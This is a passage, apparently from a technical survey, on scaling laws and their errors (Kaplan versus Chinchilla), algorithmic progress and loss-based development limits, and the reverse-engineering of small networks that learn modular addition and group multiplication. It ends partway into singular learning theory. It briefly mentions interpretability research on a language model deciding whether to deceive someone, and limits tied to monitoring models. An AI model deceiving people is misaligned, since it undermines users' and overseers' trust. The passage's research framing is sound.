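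$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a reduction of 16 per cent. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. Since loss is an average of $-\log p$, the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from about 5.9 to 9.3 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. When nothing else limited the model's performance, the exponent was 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training).

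Extending a line on logarithmic axes is easy to learn. This line is convincing because it covers a wide range of sizes. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a factor of ten, but far fewer do over a factor of a million. Kaplan and colleagues also tried other functions, such as a logarithm, and these fitted worse.

The team also deliberately ignored the details of a model's shape, after checking that they had little effect on the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. Every language model also contains an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Models with different numbers of layers followed different curves of loss against parameter count when the team included this table's entries in the count, but the curves merged into one when they left the entries out. Physicists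 often look for the variable that makes separate curves coincide, but leaving out the embeddings later caused problems.

The training in physics is easiest to see in the formula that combines model size with $D$, the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Kaplan and colleagues chose the form of their formula relating loss to model size and the amount of training text, $D$, before they fitted its four constants. They required the form to stay the same when a change of vocabulary rescales the loss, to reduce to the separate law for model size or text when the other is unlimited, and to be expandable in whole powers of $1/D$ when $D$ is large. Theorists routinely use symmetry, limiting cases and smoothness in this way to narrow down an unknown equation. The team admitted that the third requirement, smoothness,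 had much weaker support than the others. The formula fitted well except on the smallest datasets.

If Kaplan and colleagues had all stayed in physics, someone else would probably have published scaling laws for language models fairly soon, though perhaps over a narrower range and with less emphasis on how little the details matter. Their paper cites work from 2001 and 2017 that found power laws between performance and data, and a 2019 paper that made similar predictions about model size and data together.

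### How large a model to train

A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$, and doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves $C^{0.27}$ for text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that loss falls faster with text (exponent 0.095) than with model size (0.076). Kaplan and colleagues still favored size because, they argued, a larger model learns more from each token, so its training can stop earlier.

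Over the next two years, developers scaled up large language models mostly by adding parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the trade-off again with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

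- They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, and recorded the size of that model. This gave 0.50.
- They fixed compute at nine levels, varied the model size at each and found the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted the formula $L = E + A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$ to all the final losses and calculated the best size from it. This gave 0.46.

For a company that has 100 times as much compute as before, the two results lead to very different models.

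| | Model size grows as | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | $C^{0.73}$ | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | $C^{0.50}$ | 10 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their laws' prediction that the best model for Gopher's budget would be about a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on over four times as much text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and it took less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of the data and criticised the confidence intervals on the third estimate as far too narrow, but the advice to grow model size and text about equally still held.

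### Where the 0.73 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in training. Engineers usually lower it on a fixed schedule during a run, and the loss drops as the steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues planned most of their runs for about 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that reached zero only at the end. They could read off a model's loss at 13 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through, but the learning rate was then still about 98 per cent of its maximum. A run planned for 13 billion tokens would have finished with a lower loss.

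This made short runs look worse than they were, and short runs matter most at small compute budgets. At those budgets, models that were too small and trained for too long therefore looked best. The distortion faded at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

Many of the 2020 runs also used small models, with fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million. Hoffmann's team found that the line relating compute to the best model size bends slightly, so an exponent fitted to small models is too high for large ones.

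Leaving out the embeddings makes this worse, because they hold most of a small model's parameters but very few of a large one's. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128, one of the smallest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, has about 6.6 million parameters in the embeddings and 0.4 million elsewhere. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 82 million in the embeddings and 1,475 million elsewhere. The larger model has 224 times as many parameters in total, but 3,750 times as many when the embeddings are left out.

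Suppose the right amount of text is proportional to the total parameter count, as Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies. Then text also grows 224 times. Because the team also left embeddings out of its compute count, compute grows $3{,}750 \times 224 \approx 840{,}000$ times. The apparent exponent is $\log 3{,}750 / \log 840{,}000 \approx 0.60$, although the true one is 0.50. This rough calculation from two models suggests that leaving out embeddings could alone explain a large part of the gap. Researchers who later reproduced both results attributed the gap more to the counting method and small scale than to the learning-rate schedule.

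Kaplan and colleagues had another clue, because their own laws contradicted each other at large scale. On their figures, a model avoids overfitting (memorising its training text instead of learning general patterns) only if the amount of text grows as $N^{0.74}$, which is $C^{0.54}$. Under their advice, it grew only as about $C^{0.27}$. They calculated that the laws would have to fail at around $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Gopher and Chinchilla each used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is within that range. A simpler explanation was that their exponent for model size, 0.73, was too high. If size grows as $C^{0.5}$, the text needed grows only as $C^{0.37}$ while the text available grows as $C^{0.5}$, and most of the contradiction disappears. Checking formulas against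 each other is a good habit from physics and exposed a problem here, but an odd result at the edge of a theory may also come from a bad measurement.

### Whether an engineer would have noticed

An experienced machine learning engineer could well have caught the learning-rate problem. Anyone who has trained many networks has seen the loss drop at the end of a run, and would hesitate to compare a half-finished run with a finished one. Kaplan and colleagues had also seen the drop. After tests on a 3-million-parameter model, they called the choice of schedule "mostly irrelevant" as long as it ended with a decay to nearly zero, but a reading from the middle of a run doesn't meet that condition.

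However, the team already had this experience, since several of its members had built the optimised transformer code that it used. Other companies also had plenty of engineers, yet they kept training oversized models until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one exception to a general rule that practitioners have kept transformer settings close to the best available. So a lack of engineering skill does not explain the error well.

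The need to save compute is probably part of a better explanation. Reading many points from one run takes much less compute than training each model size four times with schedules of different lengths, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. The habit of ignoring detail probably contributed too. Kaplan and colleagues had good evidence that the schedule hardly affects a finished run, but then relied on measurements from unfinished ones. A physicist would recognise the mistake of using an approximation outside the range where someone had checked it. The mistake of leaving out the embeddings would have been harder for an engineer to catch, because it gave cleaner plots, which many engineers would have welcomed.

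A lower limit on the loss can also be hard to see on logarithmic axes. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a constant $E$ for this limit, but the simple law for $L(N)$ does not. If $E$ makes up two thirds of the current loss, the slope on a logarithmic plot is only a third of the exponent for the part of the loss that can still be reduced. The line bends so gradually that it can look straight over a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data.

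### Explanations from physics

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists found such laws before deriving them from the statistics of molecules. The team hoped for a similar derivation for neural networks, and warned that it is hard to know when to trust the scaling laws without one.

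The theoretical physicist Dan Roberts makes a broader version of this argument in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, an interview from just before he joined OpenAI. He compares a network's parameters to the molecules of a gas, and what the network does, such as writing a poem or solving a problem, to the gas's pressure or temperature. Roberts thinks researchers can use statistical physics to work out the network's behavior from its parameters, and his book with Sho Yaida, based on work with Boris Hanin, makes a start. The argument relies on the central limit theorem, which gives the distribution of a sum of many small, nearly independent quantities without the details of each one. Each neuron in a very wide network adds up many inputs, so a theorist can sometimes calculate how the whole network behaves without tracking individual parameters.

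However, training makes parameters depend on one another, and Roberts does not claim that this simplification holds exactly in large language models. A theory that predicts average loss very well could also miss safety problems. The pressure of a gas is an average over all its molecules, but a harmful behaviour might depend on a small part of the network and appear on one input in a million. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

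As for why the loss follows a power law at all, physicists have mostly looked to the data. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned that an exponent might roughly reflect the number of relevant features in the data, and Kaplan and other physicists later developed the idea. Suppose that the data varies in $d$ independent ways, so that one can picture it as a $d$-dimensional region. A network with $N$ parameters can divide the region into about $N$ cells and fit a simple function in each. The width of a cell shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. If the function in each cell is linear, its error is proportional to the width squared, and a loss that depends on the square of the error is proportional to the width to the fourth power:

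$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

An exponent of 0.076 then means that $d$ is about 53. In that many dimensions, ten times as many cells makes each one only 4 per cent narrower, which is why using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss so little.

This would explain why the shape of a transformer hardly matters, and it fits Roberts's suggestion that scaling laws come from the data "as long as the architecture isn't sick in some way". It is still a weak test of the theory, because nobody has a reliable independent measurement of $d$ for language, and a different assumption about the cells would change the 4. There is also some evidence that the data alone doesn't fix the exponent. If it did, a better design would lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of network,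 grows with scale.

### Algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes one way of training models. Better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute, so the line shifts over time, unlike a gas law, which stays the same from year to year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that algorithmic progress was worth about 4.5 times as much compute each year on useful tasks such as software engineering, but somewhat less than 3 times when measured by loss alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates a factor of about six per year. At that rate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train could be matched two years later with about $3 \times 10^{24}$.

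In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The change may reflect OpenAI's own circumstances more than progress in general. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. Whatever the explanation, a forecast from the 2022–2025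 trend would have been badly wrong within months.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. He attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it.

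*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the losses, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the 2020 exponent for compute applied and the algorithms had stayed the same, that fall would have taken about 260 times the compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from much smaller models and different text.

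Safety researchers use these forecasts because tests and safeguards for a stronger model take time to prepare and should ideally be ready before the model is. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers also use loss to set shared limits, which each company would cross only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting but sees problems with using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards successful answers and actions. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but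 also a lower score on the same index, 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

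## Reverse-engineering networks that learned arithmetic and group multiplication

A loss curve measures how well a model predicts, but not how it reaches its answers. Two models with the same loss could use different methods, and one could fail on untested inputs. Interpretability researchers have come closest to working out the method in very small networks that do arithmetic, because mathematicians already understand the task and a computer can check every possible input. These networks can be used to test whether knowing the right mathematics helps someone understand a network, and whether it also helps them notice that an explanation is wrong.

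### Grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where counting starts again from 0 after the highest number. On a clock with seven numbers, 0 to 6, 5 + 4 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add on a clock with 113 numbers. Each network's training data covered 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs of numbers.

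The networks soon got every practice sum right but still failed on unseen ones, so they had memorised their examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call it grokking when a network memorises first and generalises much later. It interests safety researchers because an ability appears suddenly, long after the training loss has stopped visibly changing. The networks grokked only when training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, or a similar penalty. With enough practice sums, the delay disappeared.

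### Adding by rotation

Nanda worked out from the parameters that the network had turned addition into rotation. The embedding table places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. The network stores the position as a cosine and a sine. The later layers then combine the two inputs in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

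$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This equals 1 when $c$ is right and is smaller otherwise.

Take 5 + 4 on the seven-number clock, with $k = 1$. The number 5 sits at 5/7 of a full turn, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. The number 4 sits at 4/7 of a turn, where they are −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 2/7 of a turn, so the calculation has arrived at 2 without subtracting 7. The scores for every candidate, at two frequencies, are:

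| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at 2 and differ elsewhere, so adding them increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. On a clock with 113 numbers, a single wave would hardly work, because at $k = 1$ the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda's main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

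The discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, was the technique that carried over from mathematics. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, had found early on that the network's internal numbers rise and fall in regular cycles as the inputs change. A Fourier transform of the embedding table then showed that only 6 of 56 possible frequencies had appreciable amplitude. Someone who didn't know Fourier analysis might also have seen the cycles, but would have found it much harder to work out what the network used them for.

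### Ablations and progress measures

A network can contain a pattern that doesn't affect its output, so Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the calculation and measured the loss again, a test known as ablation. The intact network had a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. When they deleted everything from its output scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, presumably because the deleted part was mostly noise. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the last hidden layer affects the output raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing blindly among 113 answers.

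They then used the same deletions to track how the network changed during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the practice sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, which means that the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with a method based on rotation, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, after weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

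This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect a new ability before it appears, but Nanda and colleagues could compute both measures only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the drop would come. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete inside each neuron, and which one dominates depends on its strength at random initialization and how well its phases align. Singular learning theory offers a different account of grokking, based on degeneracy.

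### Rearrangements as matrices

The numbers on a clock form a group, and so do the rearrangements of a set of objects. Three objects have six rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the six. The order matters, unlike in addition. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

Representation theory, a branch of pure mathematics, studies a group by assigning a matrix to each member so that the product of two members' matrices is the matrix for the two members combined. If the three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation assigns +1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Both representations are irreducible,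 meaning they do not split into smaller ones. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

| Rearrangements of three objects | Objects left in place | Trace of triangle matrix | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone (1) | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Swap two (3) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Move all three round (2) | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine the members of any finite group by multiplying such matrices. They trace the project to a conversation at a party, and they credit Joe Benton and Sam Marks with seeing that representation theory was relevant and Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the network is supposed to give each candidate $c$ the score

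$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For three objects, the trace from the triangle matrices is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for every other candidate. Adding the trace from the sign representation raises the right answer's total to 3, while the other totals are still 0 or −1. Nanda's trigonometry for modular addition is a special case of this general result, in which $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by $wa$ and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$.

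### The evidence for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea mainly on the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. One network's output scores correlated at 0.77 with the trace of the "standard" representation, which treats the rearrangements as symmetries of a four-dimensional version of the triangle, and at 0.51 with the sign. Together the two explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. The embedding tables used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for the sign. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from blind guessing.

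Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups and two kinds of network to find out whether different networks learn the same things. If they do, what researchers find in small models may also apply to large ones. The team concluded that every network used the same general algorithm, but that the choice of representations varied with the random initialization. Someone who fully understood one network would still have to examine the next to learn which representations it used.

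The explanation was weakest on how the networks multiply matrices. Their nonlinear function, ReLU, only replaces negative totals with zero, and it is not obvious how neurons that use it multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step explicitly only for one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for 11 per cent of the variation, and 12 per cent remained unexplained. The researchers guessed that the unexplained part was a by-product of doing multiplication with ReLU.

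It was also unclear why networks learned the group's standard four-dimensional representation much more often than its other one, which gives better performance for parameters of the same total size.

### The case for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They too first noticed that parts of the network concentrated on particular representations. Then they plotted the raw inputs to a single neuron and saw that they fell into a few tight clusters.

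The clusters were cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the rearrangements that leave the object in position 1 where it is. Combining each of its members with the same rearrangement gives a coset. For three objects, this subgroup has three cosets of two members each, one for each position where the object in position 1 can end up.

A neuron can use cosets to check where an object ends up. Suppose rearrangement $b$ moves the object in position 1 to position $m$, and $a$ then moves whatever is in position $n$ to position 3. Together they take the object from position 1 to position 3 exactly when $m = n$. The neuron adds a number that depends only on $m$ (say 1, 0 or −1) to a number that depends only on $n$ (−1, 0 or 1). The total is zero when $m = n$, so a nonzero total rules out every answer that sends position 1 to position 3. ReLU turns negative totals into zero,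 so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. For five objects there are 25 combinations of starting position and destination, and knowing which of them hold identifies the answer.

This mechanism needs no matrix multiplication, yet it produces most of the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues found. As the table above shows, the trace of the triangle matrix is always the number of objects left in place minus 1. A network that counts how many objects $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position therefore gives the same scores as the trace formula, apart from a constant. Even finding the matrix $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden layer does not settle whether the network multiplies matrices, because a list of where each object goes also specifies a matrix.

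Stander and colleagues checked each neuron against every subgroup of the relevant permutation group, 156 subgroups for five objects and 1,455 for six. Across 228 networks, more than 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, usually far less. They also tested their account by altering the networks. They expected that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs did no harm, as they predicted. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value was expected to help, since one neuron could then do the work of two. The average loss fell from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

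The disagreement was friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of giving offence.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. The matrix account did not explain the ReLU step. The coset account did not specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets, although a bad choice would give wrong answers, and it omitted the bias, a constant that the network adds to each output score.

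Wu and colleagues' account combines the two earlier ones. The triangle matrices rotate and reflect the plane, which also permutes the three corners of the triangle. For five objects, the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's parameters come from a pair of such points, and that a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair. Anything built from these points belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

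The account also explains why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation more often than the other one. The standard representation needs a set of only 5 points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those with smaller sets. Wu and colleagues did not set out to explain this pattern, so it is good evidence for their account.

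To test the explanation more strictly, Wu's team tried to use it to prove that the network gives right answers. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), whose first author, Jason Gross, advised the team. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. The program calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, then finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must be right.

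One can also prove a network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. An explanation is useful if it lets the program skip most of that work. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all pairs alike because of symmetry, so the program needs to check only one. If the explanation is false, the real network will differ too much from the idealised one and the proof will fail.

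For 100 networks trained on five objects, checking accuracy by running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while computing a bound from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. These bounds guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and the average guaranteed accuracy across all 100 was 50.4 per cent. The coset account gave no useful bound for any network. About half the networks had a bound near zero even under the new explanation. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs, so the weak bounds also helped identify networks they did not yet understand.

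A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The program uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, so a partly correct account can still score zero. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real insights. But they repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism as described, and got the same pattern of results. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though different results could have refuted it.

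Group theory helped at every stage of this dispute by supplying the representations to look for, the complete list of subgroups to check, and the symmetry that shortened the proofs. But it also made the matrix account more convincing than it should have been, because the account was elegant, included modular addition as a special case, and came with a theorem guaranteeing that the algorithm gives right answers. The theorem doesn't show that a particular network runs the algorithm, which is an empirical question. The ablations seemed to answer it, but a network that used cosets would have passed most of them too. Researchers made progress by looking at the raw values of single neurons, which takes no advanced mathematics, and by demanding proofs, as mathematicians habitually do.

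### One algorithm or several

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers can learn modular addition in two ways. A "clock" network adds the angles of the two inputs, as in Nanda's account. A "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks of both types, including ones that Zhong's team had published. In each type, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, and the inputs formed the same disc. They concluded that networks do not learn the clock circuit in practice.

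This revises the middle of Nanda's account and leaves the two ends standing. The neurons receive a plain sum of waves, $\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ varies from neuron to neuron. The nonlinear function then supplies the multiplication. Squaring the sum, for example, produces the term

$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi) + \cos w(a-b)$$

The first part on the right contains the answer, and the second averages out over many neurons with different values of $\varphi$.

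McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. A clock with 113 numbers can't be split into factors this way because 113 is prime, but each wave still narrows the answer to numbers that are close together when counting in steps of the right size. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets.

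Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. For a clock with 113 numbers, their formula gives four random frequencies at least an even chance of making the right answer outscore every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For 1,130 numbers, six frequencies are enough. The frequency counts in trained networks of very different sizes closely fitted a logarithm. They conjecture that approximate cosets appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only clocks and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

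A theorem now also supports the representation-theory side. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with probability one. This explains one of Chughtai and colleagues' main observations. The theorem covers two-layer networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and are trained on every pair, so it does not settle how the networks in the dispute combine their neurons.

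The same structure appears in other settings. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, also uses the Fourier method. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies a transformer that learned multiplication on a clock, which is not a group because some multiplications, such as by 0, cannot be reversed. The inputs split into separate families, and representation theory explains a substantial part of what the transformer does within each.

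There is good evidence that small networks trained on these tasks use methods from one family, but it is harder to predict which of those methods a given network will use. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theories have not fully explained why training produces Fourier structure, because they start by assuming that it matters. Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, treats which algorithm training selects when many fit the data as a central question.

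### How much carries over to language models

The best evidence that these findings extend to language models also concerns addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line, and that changing a number's position on the helix changes the model's answer. Nobody had trained those models specifically to add, so the circles don't seem to be limited to toy tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by the clock method. The work on clocks and pizzas is a reason to be cautious about this proposal, because finding a circle in the activations is not enough to establish how the model combines two numbers.

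In 2024, however, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb. Individual neurons respond to narrow patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and the model produces the right answer when enough of them support it. The two findings may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every number ending in 4 also responds periodically. But a large collection of rules is much harder to describe completely than five waves, and it may fail in cases that no formula would predict.

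Reverse-engineering is less likely to succeed outside arithmetic. Stander and colleagues had a small network, a task that mathematicians have studied in depth, and access to every possible input, but they still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions. A researcher studying how a language model decides whether to deceive someone has none of these advantages, and some researchers doubt that anyone will ever reverse-engineer such a model completely.

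Proofs are difficult even for very simple networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies a one-layer transformer whose only task is to pick the largest of a few numbers, and identifies the main obstacle as small unexplained errors that compound from one step of the calculation to the next. It suggests giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating how the network typically behaves, which is closer to how a physicist would treat the problem.

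## Singular learning theory, from algebraic geometry to trained networks

When a small network groks, it replaces memorised answers with a general method while the training loss barely changes. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, provides another number that might reveal this change by measuring how freely the parameters can vary without increasing the loss. The theory depends on algebraic geometry, which few machine learning researchers know, so it is a good test of whether advanced pure mathematics helps with experiments.

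### Bowls and crossings

Fitting a straight line to a set of points gives one best slope and one best intercept. Moving away from them raises the loss roughly as the square of the distance, so the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum. Statisticians call such a model regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a regular model as one that makes different predictions for every different parameter setting and whose predictions respond to a small change in any direction. Much of classical statistics assumes that models are regular, including the usual rule for comparing models, which applies the same penalty for every parameter.

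Neural networks break both conditions. If a neuron multiplies its input by $a$ and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by $b$, then doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the network's output unchanged. When $b$ is zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the output, so $a$ can have any value. If the neuron isn't needed to fit the data, the loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes. The best settings then form a cross, and no bowl fits the loss at its centre at any scale. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

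Watanabe's approach was to ask how quickly the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the tolerance for error shrinks. Compare two losses with two parameters each:

$$K_{\text{bowl}} = w_1^2 + w_2^2 \qquad\qquad K_{\text{cross}} = w_1^2\, w_2^2$$

With both parameters between −1 and 1, the table gives the share of all settings whose loss is below the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Bowl | Cross |
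|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

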